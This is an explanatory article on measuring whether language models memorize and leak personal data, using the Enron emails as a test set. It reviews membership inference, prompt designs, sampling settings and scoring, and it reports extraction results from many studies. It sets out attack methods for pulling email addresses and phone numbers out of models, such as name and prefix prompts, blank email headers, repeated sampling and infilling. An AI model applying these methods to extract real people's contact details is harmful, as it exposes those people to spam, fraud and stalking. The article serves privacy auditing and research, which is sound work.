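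Even with complete records of the training data, unseen text can be hard to find. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) worked with OLMo 2, a family of models whose developer published the data from every stage of training. They used infini-gram, an index that finds any string in a very large body of text, to measure what share of each candidate document's 13-token runs also occurred in the training data (tokens are words or word fragments). They accepted a document as unseen if the share was below 20%. No candidate passed from two of the sources, one of which was scientific papers.

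An email address may be shorter than 13 tokens, so a privacy tester has to search for the address itself. Khaderi and colleagues did this with a collection of Wikipedia text from which they supplied passages to their models, to make sure that any Enron details came from the models and not the passages. They searched all 1,801,350 lines in five forms, since the collection's formatting could have broken up an address. They found 65 strings that looked like email addresses, such as "folding@home", and 14 that looked like phone numbers, mostly ISBNs. None was on their list of Enron details, although 119 lines mentioned Enron. The collection could still have contained personal data that wasn't on the list.

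### When the record is partial

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a collection called WebText, which outsiders later rebuilt as OpenWebText. Before fine-tuning GPT-2 on the Enron emails, *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) checked whether OpenWebText contained them. The researchers looked for exact copies of the emails, read all of the few dozen passages that mentioned Enron, and searched for the secrets they planned to test. They found no matches and concluded that GPT-2 had not trained on the emails. That conclusion is a little too strong, because a rebuilt collection can differ from the original, but few fine-tuning studies have checked as carefully.

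Llama 2 could not have already seen the same study's second dataset, which did not exist when Meta released the model. This argument does not work for the Enron emails, which are older than any of these models.

### When the developer publishes nothing

Developers keep the training data secret for closed models and for many that anyone can download, including Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, so a tester can't look up what these models were trained on.

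It is almost impossible to show that such a model has not seen the Enron emails. The web holds many copies of them, as well as databases and benchmarks that researchers have built from them and news stories that quote them. A developer could leave out the official file and still collect many of the same addresses from other pages.

Showing that a model has trained on the Enron emails is easier than showing that it has not. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* tested three models before the further training that was its main subject. It asked each model for 200 Enron email addresses, excluding any that followed an obvious pattern such as first name, dot, surname. DeepSeek-V3.1 produced 31 of them, Qwen3.5-397B produced 10 and Qwen3-8B produced one. None produced any of 100 decoys, invented records that were never in the training data. DeepSeek-V3.1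 is unlikely to have guessed 31 unusual addresses by chance, so it had almost certainly trained on text that contained them, though not necessarily on the Enron corpus itself. The single address from Qwen3-8B is much weaker evidence.

### How membership inference works

Membership inference promises a more general answer. It means judging from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, describe the usual way to evaluate a method, which comes down to four steps:

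1. Collect some texts that were in the training data (members) and some that were not (non-members).
2. Run each text through the model and calculate a score. The simplest is the loss, which measures how improbable the model found the text.
3. Pick a threshold and label every text with a lower loss a member.
4. Compare the labels with the truth, and repeat for every possible threshold.

The result is usually a single number called the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen member gets a more member-like score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1.

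The loss alone is a rough guide, because some text, such as "please see the attached file", is easy to predict whether or not a model has trained on it. A refinement called Zlib compares the loss with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text. Another, Min-K, uses only the least probable tokens, which in Odile's email might be her surname and the digits of her number.

These methods perform poorly on the data a model first trained on. Wang and colleagues used Pythia, whose training data and training order are public. They took the model as it was 97,000 steps into training and compared text it had already processed with text it would reach later. A random shuffle had determined which text came first, so the two sets had no other systematic differences. They tested six methods on models of five sizes. The scores ranged from 0.487 to 0.513, none significantly better than guessing.

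Shi and colleagues got somewhat higher scores from OLMo 2. The best of their 18 methods averaged 0.68 over all stages of training, but collections of mathematics problems raised the average because they were much easier to detect than other text. Zlib scored 0.59 on data from the first stage.

Results for personal details are no better. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* tested eight methods on passages centred on an email address, in 25 languages, and found scores between 0.50 and 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. Even these scores may overstate how well the methods work, because the study flipped any score below 0.5 to the same distance above it (0.47 became 0.53), so random variation could not pull an average below chance.

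Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tried a much more expensive approach, training many extra models to learn how a model behaves with and without a given record in its training data. It worked on models of up to a billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), but the AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Someone testing a large commercial model could not afford to train the extra models and would not know what data to train them on.

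*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) offers two explanations for the weak results. A model trained on an enormous amount of text, seeing it only once, may retain little of any one document. Documents in the training data (members) and documents outside it (non-members) also share so many phrases that the distinction between them becomes unclear. Office email has this second problem because people quote each other. If a message was not in the training data but three replies quoting it were, it is unclear whether the message should be labeled a member.

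### Comparisons that prove nothing

Some published scores are far higher, but many come from unfair comparisons. WikiMIA, a popular test set, took its members from Wikipedia articles written before 2017 and its non-members from articles written after the start of 2023. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) trained a simple program to tell the two groups apart by their words, without using a language model. It identified 94.7% of the members while mislabeling 5% of the non-members, compared with 43.2% for the best published method, which did use a language model.

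The same trick beat the published methods on all eight test sets that Das and colleagues tried. In one set of scientific papers, looking at the years in the citations was enough. In another, the members came from February 2023 and the non-members from just a month later, but the March papers were about 25 times more likely to contain either "GPT-4" or a term from a conference deadline that month. *SoK* (2024) found strong differences of this kind in all six datasets it examined, all of which researchers had assembled after the models came out. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched their own members and non-members, scores changed by up to 0.42.

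A tester who tries membership inference on the Enron emails faces the same difficulty. The tester needs comparison emails that the model was not trained on, written by similar people about similar things at around the same time. Emails from another company and another year are unsuitable because a program could separate the two sets by looking for the word "Enron". The few Enron emails that EleutherAI held back from the Pile come closest, but they help only with models trained on the Pile, and for those models the tester can already look up whether an email was in the training data.

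*Excess Separability* (2026) describes a more promising variant that combines weak signals from many records to judge the dataset as a whole. This suits a tester who wants to know about the corpus rather than Odile in particular. It still requires a fair comparison set of emails the model hasn't seen.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) makes a more basic objection. To prove that a model trained on a record, one must show that the method would rarely flag a model that had not, and usually nobody can measure that false positive rate. The paper allows three exceptions: random canaries planted in advance, watermarked data, and extraction of the text from the model. Only extraction is available for the Enron emails, which have been online since 2003. In an October 2026 talk, summarized in RC Trust's *When language models remember too much*, the computer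 scientist Ivan Habernal likewise called membership inference evidence but not definitive proof.

With a closed model, it makes sense to try extracting some hard-to-guess addresses. If the model produces several, it is contaminated, but even if it produces none, the tester should still assume that it may be.

### Fine-tuning studies with and without a baseline

*Does fine-tuning GPT-3 with the OpenAI API leak personally-identifiable information?* (Sun, Zemour and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments on GPT-3, a closed model, and deals with contamination in only one of them.

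In the first, they fine-tuned GPT-3 to sort Enron emails into folders. They then had it generate text 1,800 times, half the time from an empty prompt and half from random scraps of web text. They did the same with the original GPT-3 and struck out every item that both models had produced. This left 256 items, about 4% of those in the fine-tuning data. (The researchers used a broad definition of PII, which took in company names and sums of money.)

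Subtracting the original model's output was a good precaution, but it doesn't remove everything the model had already memorized. Generation is partly random, so even two runs of the same model produce different lists, and subtracting one from the other leaves some items. The original GPT-3 was also unlikely to write about Enron when given an empty prompt, whereas a model just trained on thousands of Enron emails might do so constantly. Some of the 256 items could therefore be things that GPT-3 had memorized before this training and became more likely to output after it.

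In the second experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on 149 emails to write a message from its subject line. It reproduced 27.8% of the PII in those emails when prompted with their subject lines, and 26.3% when prompted with subject lines it had not trained on. This time they did not subtract a baseline, reasoning that much of the output was obviously specific to Enron. But GPT-3 could also have produced such output if it had already trained on the Enron emails, so without a baseline it is impossible to tell how much of the 27.8% came from fine-tuning.

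In *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models*, Marchyok, Coalson and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-Neo, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Llama 3 8B on the Enron emails. They extracted up to 12,186 different email addresses from Llama 3 8B but, as in the earlier work, gave no count for any of the models before fine-tuning. GPT-Neo had already been trained on Enron emails, which are part of the Pile, and Meta has not published what Llama 3 was trained on. The missing counts matter little for the paper's main claim, which is about how much one extraction method adds to others on the same fine-tuned model. But some of the 12,186 addresses may have been learned before fine-tuning, so the total doesn't measure what the model learned from it.

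One of their side results shows why a baseline would have helped. They also fine-tuned GPT-Neo with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change a trained model's behaviour. This cut the phone numbers extracted by one method from 135 to none on a collection of mailing-list emails, but only from 1,957 to 568 on Enron. GPT-Neo may have already learned the remaining 568 from the Pile, or they may appear in many emails, and a limit on each record protects repeated numbers less well. The number of Enron email addresses extracted fell much further, from 2,428 to 91, which the first explanation doesn't easily account for. Running the same prompts on the original GPT-Neo would have shown how many of the phone numbers it could already produce.

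### Testing before and after

The basic remedy is to give the model the same test before and after fine-tuning. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (Wang and Asokan, 2026) does this with LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, two models that can fill in missing words anywhere in a text. Wang and Asokan fine-tuned each model on 10,000 Enron messages, then blanked out the personal details in those messages and had the model fill the gaps.

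| Model and detail | Recovered before | Recovered after | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B, email addresses | 1.4% | 40.5% | 39.1 |
| LLaDA-8B, phone numbers | 0.3% | 28.9% | 28.6 |
| Dream-7B, email addresses | 2.1% | 10.8% | 8.7 |
| Dream-7B, phone numbers | 0.1% | 35.8% | 35.7 |

The training data of both models is secret, but their scores before fine-tuning were so low that contamination can't account for much of the result, unless fine-tuning also restored their ability to reproduce data memorized earlier. The paper's comparison with Llama 2 is harder to interpret because it includes only the score after fine-tuning, 35.9% for email addresses.

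In an invented example, a tester has a list of 200 people and their addresses. Given the names, the base model recovers 8 addresses, or 4%. The tester then fine-tunes the model on emails that contain all 200 addresses and repeats the test with the same prompts, settings and number of attempts. The model now recovers 30 addresses, or 15%, including the original 8. Fine-tuning therefore accounts for at most 22 addresses, or 11 percentage points, so reporting only the 15% would overstate its effect.

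It is "at most" because fine-tuning can also bring out addresses the model had already memorized. In *Sleeping Secrets*, the same further training made more addresses recoverable from a model that had previously trained on them, but not from a matched model that hadn't.

To find out how much of the gain is of this kind, the tester can fine-tune a second copy of the base model on similar office mail that contains none of the 200 addresses. Suppose this copy recovers 14. Then 6 of the 22 extra addresses can be recovered without training on the records, so the gain from the records themselves is 16 addresses, or 8 percentage points. The tester must check that none of the 200 addresses appears in a quoted reply or signature in the substitute mail.

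Better still, the tester can fine-tune a model of similar size and design that never trained on the Enron emails. Anything the attack recovers from it, beyond lucky guesses, must come from fine-tuning. *Simple Yet Effective* (2025), a study of models fine-tuned on Chinese legal documents, excluded whatever the base models could already produce. It then repeated the attack on OLMo 2 and Llama 2, which it said had not trained on such documents, and the attack worked about as well as on the Chinese models. Anyone can check that claim for OLMo 2, whose training data is published, but for Llama 2 it is an assumption.

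### Refusals

A model may also decline to answer, and a simple count of leaks treats a refusal the same as having memorized nothing. On the name prompts in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Qwen3-8B refused about 86% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.1 about 9%. Some of the gap between their scores, one address for Qwen3-8B and 31 for DeepSeek-V3.1, may therefore reflect how often they refused more than how much they had memorized.

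Because the Enron emails are famous, a model might refuse questions about them more or less often than questions about other private mail. A model trained on many papers that describe them as public research data might discuss them more freely than a hospital's emails. Or a developer who knows that testers use the Enron emails might have trained the model to refuse questions about them, which would make it look safer than it is with other people's data. The closest evidence comes from *Scout* (2025), a study of software for examining digital evidence. Llama models often refused to analyse the Enron emails, apparently because they recognized them as private correspondence, so the researchers switched to a more compliant model derived from Llama. The Llama models might have refused to analyse any mail that looked private, so this doesn't show that they recognized the Enron emails in particular.

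To check whether the Enron name changes how often a model refuses, a tester can ask the same questions about invented employees of an invented company. If the model refuses 60% of the Enron questions and 20% of the invented ones, its refusals depend on the name, and its Enron score is a poor guide to how it would treat anyone else's mail.

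## Running the test: prompts, settings and scores

Once testers know whether a model was trained on the emails, they can use the emails to score it. This involves a series of small decisions, most of which change the score. For example, suppose the collection includes an email that Odile Farnborough sent to a colleague in May 2001: "Dermot, the valves are stuck in Tulsa again. I'm working from home this week, so write to me at odilef77@example.com."

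### From raw emails to a list of targets

The tester first splits each message into a header (sender, recipients and date) and a body. For a model trained on the Pile, the tester uses only the body. A search pattern then finds every string in the bodies that has the form of an email address, including Odile's.

The tester needs to match each email address to its owner. Jie Huang, Hanyin Shao and Kevin Chang did this with the help of an Enron database at the University of California, Berkeley, in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, which became the pattern for later tests. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* used software to find names in the text around each address, and kept only passages with exactly one name. This rule can still assign an address to the wrong person. Odile's email mentions only Dermot, so the tester would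 list her address as his, and a model that correctly linked it to Odile would score zero.

Huang and colleagues excluded enron.com addresses because they are easy to guess from the owner's name. They also dropped names of more than three words, which they treated as probable errors, and domains that appeared fewer than three times, because some of their prompts needed other addresses from the same domain. That left 3,238 pairs. This selection is hard to reproduce exactly. *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* reported using exactly the same method but got 3,294 pairs, while Nakka, Frikha and colleagues (2024), in *PII-Scope*, counted 3,333 people in Huang and colleagues' list.

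The tester should then remove duplicates. An address in somebody's signature can appear in hundreds of messages, and unless it is listed only once, a few busy correspondents will dominate the score. The tester should also record how often each address occurs in the training data, because the same model will score very differently on rare addresses and common ones. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, the seven models together recovered 3 of the 1,806 addresses that occurred once in the training data, and 1,191 of the 4,422 that occurred at least 50 times.

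People on the list can also share an email domain. Nakka and colleagues found only 404 domains among the 3,333 people, and the 30 most common covered about 45% of the people. If the prompt includes other people's addresses as examples, one of them may reveal the domain, which is half of the answer. The researchers kept one person per domain, removed 32 whose names were too short or unclear, and set 64 aside to serve as examples, which left 308 to test. Each recovered address therefore adds about a third of a percentage point to the score.

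### Prefix, name and free recall

Testers use three main kinds of prompt, which assume different amounts of knowledge in an attacker.

| Prompt | Example | What the attacker already has | The risk it stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | "I'm working from home this week, so write to me at" | The words before the detail in the training text | A model completes somebody's draft with a stranger's details |
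| Name | "The email address of Odile Farnborough is" | A person's name | A fraudster or stalker looks for one particular person |
| Free recall | "Please list some personal email addresses" | Nothing about anyone | A spammer harvests addresses, or a user receives one without asking |

A prefix prompt is the most direct check of whether a model stored a string, because it recreates the text in which the string appeared. It makes less sense as an attack. Huang and colleagues pointed out that if the training data is public, anyone who has found the words before Odile's address can read the address there too, and if the data is private, an outsider doesn't have those words. The more realistic danger is an accidental leak. An assistant that helps people write email might complete "so write to me at" with Odile's address because the phrase is close enough to the words that preceded it in the training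 data.

A name prompt is closer to the attack most people fear, because the attacker needs no access to the training data. The attacker can also add other known details, such as the person's employer or a few colleagues' addresses that show the usual format. These details make the results harder to interpret, because they help the model guess the answer as well as recall it from its training data.

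Free recall finds the data a model produces most easily. One version prompts the model with an email header whose From, To and Subject lines are blank. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, GPT-J produced an average of 374 different real Enron addresses in 5,000 attempts with blank headers. It produced 413 when prompted with the first twelve words of real Enron emails instead. Real text made a bigger difference for phone numbers, raising the count from 76 to 180. The blank header probably works because it looks like the start of the emails in the training data. But the test counted any address on a list of 86,689, so it doesn't show that a blank header would produce Odile's address.

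A low score on one kind of prompt doesn't guarantee a low score on another. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* used all three kinds of prompt on a multilingual model with 13 billion parameters. Prefix prompts recovered 527 email addresses and free recall recovered 140, although many of the 140 were general addresses, such as an office's "info@" address. Free recall produced none of the details that the other two kinds of prompt recovered.

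### Sampling settings

The decoding method is the rule that picks each token from the probabilities the model assigns. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output every time. Random sampling draws a token in proportion to the probabilities. Temperature adjusts those probabilities before the draw. Values below 1 make likely tokens even more likely, values above 1 give unlikely tokens a better chance, and 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Top-40 sampling limits the draw to the 40 most probable tokens. Beam search tracks several partial continuations at once and returns the one with the highest overall probability.

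Huang and colleagues gave the largest GPT-Neo model, with 2.7 billion parameters, the 100 tokens before each email address and tried three ways of generating the text that followed. In a single attempt, greedy decoding recovered 7.60% of the addresses, beam search 7.57% and sampling from the top 50 tokens 5.28%. Greedy decoding takes little compute, is repeatable and does well on a single attempt, which explains why most early tests used it. It is less realistic, since many services sample at random and their users can ask again.

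The number of samples matters at least as much in free recall. In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 on cases from the European Court of Human Rights and then sampled from it with an empty prompt. After 500,000 tokens, about half of the personal details in the output were real. After 4 million tokens, 30% were real, although the model had produced 23% of all the personal details in the training data. Because longer sampling produces more real details but also a larger share of false ones, a count of leaks means little unless the tester also reports how much text the model wrote.

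Random sampling also makes results vary between runs. *On the Privacy of LLMs* repeated each test three times with different random seeds, and the 95% interval around GPT-J's 374 addresses was ±75. A difference of 30 addresses between two models tested once each could easily be due to chance.

### Matching outputs to the list

The tester searches for personal details only in the model's continuation, not in the prompt. In two runs from *On the Privacy of LLMs*, however, the software couldn't find the prompt at the start of 1.0% and 1.4% of outputs, so it searched those outputs in full, which may have inflated the counts. Before comparing details, the tester should remove differences that don't matter, such as capital letters in an email address or brackets and hyphens in a phone number.

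For prefix and name prompts, testers also have to choose where in the output a correct address counts. Huang and colleagues generated 100 tokens and accepted only the first email address. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* counted a hit if the target appeared anywhere in the output. If a model listed ten addresses with Odile's last, it would fail under the first rule and pass under the second.

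How close a match has to be depends on the target. In *PrivacyGuard*, an auditing toolkit from Meta, Melis, Grange and colleagues (2025) tested Pythia-12B on 10,000 Enron emails. They gave the model 50 tokens and looked for the next 50. With greedy decoding, 4.5% of the outputs matched exactly and 4.9% contained the target text. When they also accepted outputs that shared more than 80% of the target's tokens in the right order, the rate was 6.45%. The looser rule is reasonable for a passage, which a reader would recognize despite a changed word, but wrong for contact details, because a phone number with one wrong digit doesn't reach the right person.

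### From matches to a score

The usual score is the share of targets recovered. If a tester prompts the model once for each of 400 people and gets 20 exact matches, the score is 20 divided by 400, or 5%.

If the tester samples several outputs per person, the score becomes recall within *k* attempts, the share of people whose detail appears in at least one of *k* outputs. With ten outputs per person, the model might produce 36 of the 400 addresses at least once, for a recall of 9%. Two papers could therefore report 9% and 5% for the same model because they sampled different numbers of outputs.

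Free recall has no particular target, so the tester counts the different real details across all the outputs and divides by the number on the whole list. In one run, GPT-J produced 374 of the 86,689 addresses on the list, or 0.4%. All seven models together produced 1,843, or 2.1%, over all 63 runs. Both the count and the percentage belong in the results, because 0.4% sounds tiny even though it represents 374 people's addresses.

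These scores treat a target that the model nearly produced the same as one it never came near. The log-probability of the target, given the prompt, is more sensitive. If the target consists of the tokens t₁, t₂ and so on up to tᵣ, then

log P(target | prompt) = log P(t₁ | prompt) + log P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) + … + log P(tᵣ | prompt, t₁, …, tᵣ₋₁)

Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the next correct token, assuming all the earlier ones were correct. Suppose Odile's address splits into four tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. Their product is 0.194, so the model has a 19.4% chance of writing the whole address in one attempt. The score is the natural logarithm of 0.194, which is −1.64. A score closer to zero means the model is more likely to produce the target.

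The tester can calculate this without generating any text, but needs the model's token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. Scores also fall as targets get longer, so comparing a short address with a long one is unfair. A high score doesn't prove memorization, because an address that follows from the person's name is probable even if the model hasn't memorized it.

### How likely a leak is within n tries

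Suppose the model in the example gives a wrong first token a probability of 0.4 and the right one 0.3. Greedy decoding picks the wrong token every time, so it never produces Odile's address. A yes-or-no test would record that the model hadn't memorized the address, but a user who sampled at random would get it about one time in five.

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, proposed a score that allows for this. If q is the chance of producing the target in one try, the chance of missing it is 1 − q, and the chance of missing it in n independent tries is (1 − q)ⁿ. Therefore

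chance of at least one success in n tries = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

To reach a chance of at least p, a user needs

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

For Odile's address, with q at 0.194, four tries give a more than 50% chance of producing it at least once, and 14 give a 95% chance. Hayes and colleagues call a target (n, p)-extractable if n tries produce it with a probability of at least p. They calculate q from the token probabilities, as above, so the method takes no more computation than a single attempt. The calculation has to use the probabilities after the sampling settings are applied, because settings such as top-40 sampling reduce some tokens' probabilities to zero. As a check, they generated 1,000 outputs for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed success rates matched the formula.

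One real passage in the study behaved much like the example. The model ranked the correct token first at each of the first 36 steps, second at the 37th, and first again at every later step. Greedy decoding chose the wrong token at the 37th step and never returned to the correct text. Random sampling had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole passage.

They measured the effect on 10,000 Enron emails, again with 50 tokens as the prompt and the next 50 as the target. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the targets from Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% from Pythia 12B. Top-40 sampling, with as many tries as needed, extracted up to 9.04% and 16.07%, respectively. Pythia 1B leaked more than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding but less under sampling, at every number of tries.

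Greedy decoding can also overstate the risk. When a target counted only if users had an even chance of getting it, the rate for Pythia 2.8B stayed below the greedy rate until users had more than 17 tries. Hayes and colleagues deliberately recommend no standard values for n and p. For personal details, they suggest caution about even a small chance, because an attacker may be able to check which answers are real. A company that limits how often each user can query its model could set n to that limit, though an attacker with several accounts would get more tries.

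With enough tries, a model might also produce a specific text by chance, without having trained on it. To measure how often this happens, the team ran Pythia 2.8B on 10,000 emails from a 2007 spam collection. Even when they required only a 10% chance of success, the rate was effectively zero up to 50,000 tries and stayed below 1% after that, compared with more than 5% for the Enron emails. The true rate for unseen text may be even lower, because the spam collection includes news digests.

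These percentages describe passages of 50 tokens, most of which contain nothing private, so 9.04% is not the share of phone numbers that Pythia leaks. They also depend on which emails the tester picks. Melis and colleagues later used the same method and model and got a greedy rate of 4.5%, compared with 3.07% for Hayes and colleagues. The most likely reason for the gap is that Hayes and colleagues, as Melis and colleagues note, didn't fully describe how they filtered and sampled the emails.

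The formula also works for models that fill in tokens in varying order instead of from left to right. For these models, *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) multiplies together the probabilities of the correct tokens, each taken at the step where the model fills in that token.

### The studies that set the pattern

Carlini and colleagues had extracted card numbers from a small model trained on Enron emails by 2019, but the test in its present form dates from 2022, when Huang and colleagues distinguished memorization from association. A model has memorized an email address if some passage from its training text can prompt it to produce the address. It has associated the address with its owner if an attacker who has never seen the training text can extract the address, usually by giving the owner's name.

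GPT-Neo was much better at recovering an address from the text before it than from a name. Given the 200 tokens before each address, the largest version recovered 285 of the 3,238 addresses, or 8.80%. With 50 tokens it recovered 5.47%, and the smallest version never recovered more than 1.11%. Given only a name, in three different wordings, the largest version got at most one address right. A fourth wording, which imitated the line that email programs insert above a forwarded message, recovered 40. Huang and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was continuing familiar text more than looking up a person's address. They also acknowledged that this wording did not fully follow their own rules, because they had found it by reading the training data.

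Scores rose sharply when the prompt revealed the domain. With five examples of other people's addresses at the same domain, the largest model got 37.06% right. But a rule that copied the most common pattern in the examples, such as initial plus surname, got 46.85% right without any language model. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models were "relatively safe" because an attacker could seldom use them to get a particular person's address, but warned that larger models might get more addresses right.

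Lukas and colleagues (2023) organized their tests around the attacker instead. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on three collections, including the Enron emails, and distinguished three attacks:

- In extraction, the attacker knows nothing about the training text and collects whatever personal details the model produces. This is free recall.
- In reconstruction, the attacker has a passage with a detail blacked out and tries to restore it.
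- In inference, the attacker has the same passage and a list of candidates that includes the right one.

A tester could try inference on Odile with just two ordinary documents, a staff directory and a redacted email reading "[blank] has asked for medical leave from Monday".

To test extraction, Lukas and colleagues sampled 15,000 outputs from an empty prompt and discarded anything that the original GPT-2 also produced in 50,000 samples. On the Enron emails, the three model sizes they tested reproduced between 6.3% and 7.2% of the personal details, and between 27% and 35% of the details the models produced were real. For reconstruction, earlier work had the model continue from the words before the gap. Lukas and colleagues instead had the model suggest 64 candidates, put each one into the gap and kept the one that made the whole passage most probable. This raised the share of names restored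 from 2.19% to 15.25% on the largest GPT-2, because an email often contains more clues to a missing name after the gap than before it. For inference, the second-largest version picked the right name out of 100 candidates 50.5% of the time, compared with 1% for random guessing.

*DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad assessment of the closed models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, used Huang and colleagues' list and prompts to test them. Its researchers didn't know whether OpenAI had trained on the Enron emails, but assumed it had because the Pile contains them. The table compares their results with those for the largest GPT-Neo, using the simplest wording of the name prompt ("the email address of … is").

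| Prompt | GPT-Neo 2.7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 200 tokens before the address | 8.80% | 5.23% | 3.19% |
| Name only | 0.03% | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| Name and five example pairs, domain unknown | 0.59% | 0.15% | 0.30% |
| Name and five example pairs from the same domain | 37.06% | 27.72% | 48.19% |

The last row is doubtful evidence that GPT-4 reveals more of its training data than GPT-Neo does, though *DecodingTrust* treated it that way. The examples gave away the domain, which GPT-4 got right 98.69% of the time, so it only had to supply the part before the @ sign. Its score of 48.19% is barely above the 46.85% that Huang and colleagues' rule achieved on nearly the same list. The prefix scores are better evidence of memorization, but they are probably too low, because both models sometimes replied that the text didn't contain enough information. GPT-4 would rank as the leakiest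 of the three models on the last row alone, but as the safest on the first row alone.

### What recent benchmarks have kept and changed

Researchers still use much of the 2022 design. They test mostly email addresses and phone numbers, use models trained on the Pile, and often reuse Huang and colleagues' list and prompts. *PII-Scope*, for example, tests GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B with the same four name prompts.

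The main change is the number of attempts. Nakka and colleagues found that one prompt per person badly understates leakage. When they repeated and varied their prompts, and used addresses already extracted as examples in the next round, the share recovered rose up to fivefold. Single-prompt scores also varied with details that papers seldom report, such as which example pairs the prompt included. *On the Privacy of LLMs* adds repeated runs, and *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* measures how much of each answer the prompt already contains.

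Newer kinds of model need different prompts. Wang and Asokan tested a version of LLaDA-8B fine-tuned on Enron emails. The model recovered 1.95% of email addresses when given only the text before the missing address, and 6.33% when given the text on both sides. On emails outside the fine-tuning data, neither figure exceeded 0.12%. A tester who prompted such a model with only the text before the address would miss about two thirds of the addresses that someone with a redacted email could recover.

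## Separating real leaks from invented, copied and guessed details

A model can output an email address without having memorized it. It may have invented the address, copied it from the prompt or guessed it from the owner's name. Checking against the ground truth removes most invented addresses. Copied and correctly guessed addresses pass that check because they are real, so the tester has to look for them separately.

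### Invented details

A model prompted with "please send an email to" will almost always write something in the form of an email address, whether or not the address exists. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Karima Makhlouf and colleagues measured how much of this output is real. They tested seven models trained on the Pile: four sizes of Pythia, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters; two sizes of GPT-Neo; and GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters. They checked the output against 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers from the Enron emails.

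In each run, the researchers gave one model 5,000 prompts of one kind: blank email headers, the openings of real Enron emails, or ready-made sentences that lead up to a contact detail. The 63 runs produced 315,000 outputs. For each run, they counted the distinct strings that looked like an address or a ten-digit phone number, and how many of those were in the ground truth.

With the ready-made sentences, the larger GPT-Neo wrote an average of 1,632 different address-like strings per run, and 27 of them were real. It also wrote 939 phone-like strings, of which 15 were real. Other models and prompts did better, but invented strings always made up most of the output.

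| Model and prompt | Address-like strings per run | In the ground truth | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M, blank header | 379 | 1 | 0.3% |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B, ready-made sentence | 1,632 | 27 | 1.7% |
| Pythia 1.4B, blank header | 6,382 | 263 | 4.1% |
| GPT-J 6B, blank header | 4,963 | 374 | 7.5% |

A tester who counted address-like strings without checking whether they were real would rank Pythia 1.4B as leakier than GPT-J, although GPT-J produced about 40% more real addresses. Raw counts also obscure how steeply leakage rises with model size. With blank headers, the four Pythia models produced 1, 6, 88 and 263 real addresses per run. The largest was about nine times the size of the second smallest and leaked about 40 times as many. Every model produced fewer real addresses when prompted with the ready-made sentences than with the blank headers. Among models of similar size, neither the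 Pythia nor the GPT-Neo family leaked consistently more.

Some of the remaining 1,605 strings from GPT-Neo may also be real addresses. The ground truth covers only Enron, so a real address from another part of the Pile would count as a miss, and the verified figure is therefore a minimum.

Makhlouf and colleagues chose the larger GPT-Neo and the ready-made sentences to repeat part of an earlier study, *The Good and The Bad* (2024). That study was mainly about retrieval, in which software fetches documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Its baseline test without retrieval used the same model and number of prompts as Makhlouf and colleagues, and it reported 245 email addresses and 27 phone numbers. The paper doesn't describe checking these against the training data.

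The 245 can't be corrected to 27, because the two studies differed too much. Makhlouf and colleagues used different sampling settings to generate text, drew each run's prompts from the email and phone sentences combined, and left out web addresses, which the earlier study had included. Their raw counts were nearly seven times as high for email addresses and about 35 times as high for phone numbers, so the two set-ups clearly produced very different text. The repeat shows that a raw count can be far above the number of real leaks, but not how many of the original 245 were real.

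### Copied details

Many prompts contain personal details. A name prompt may include a few colleagues' addresses as examples, and a prompt taken from the opening of a real email may quote somebody's signature. Suppose a tester gives a model Dermot's address as an example and asks for Odile's, and the model answers with Dermot's. His address is in the ground truth, so the answer counts as a match, even though the model only copied it from the prompt.

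Makhlouf and colleagues searched only the model's continuation, which avoids counting words in the tester's prompt. But the search would still count any personal details the model copied from the prompt into its continuation. Their blank headers and ready-made sentences contained no personal details to copy. The openings of real emails might contain some, and if a model repeated an address from one of them, the search would count it as a leak.

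To remove copies, the tester compares each output with its full input and strikes any detail that appears in both. The full input includes hidden instructions, earlier turns of the conversation and documents that the software fetched. In a long conversation, copies can make up a large part of the raw matches. The tester should compare each output only with its own input, not with the inputs for the whole run. If Dermot's address is in prompt 12 and the model also produces it in answer to prompt 800, whose full input doesn't contain it, the second appearance is a leak.

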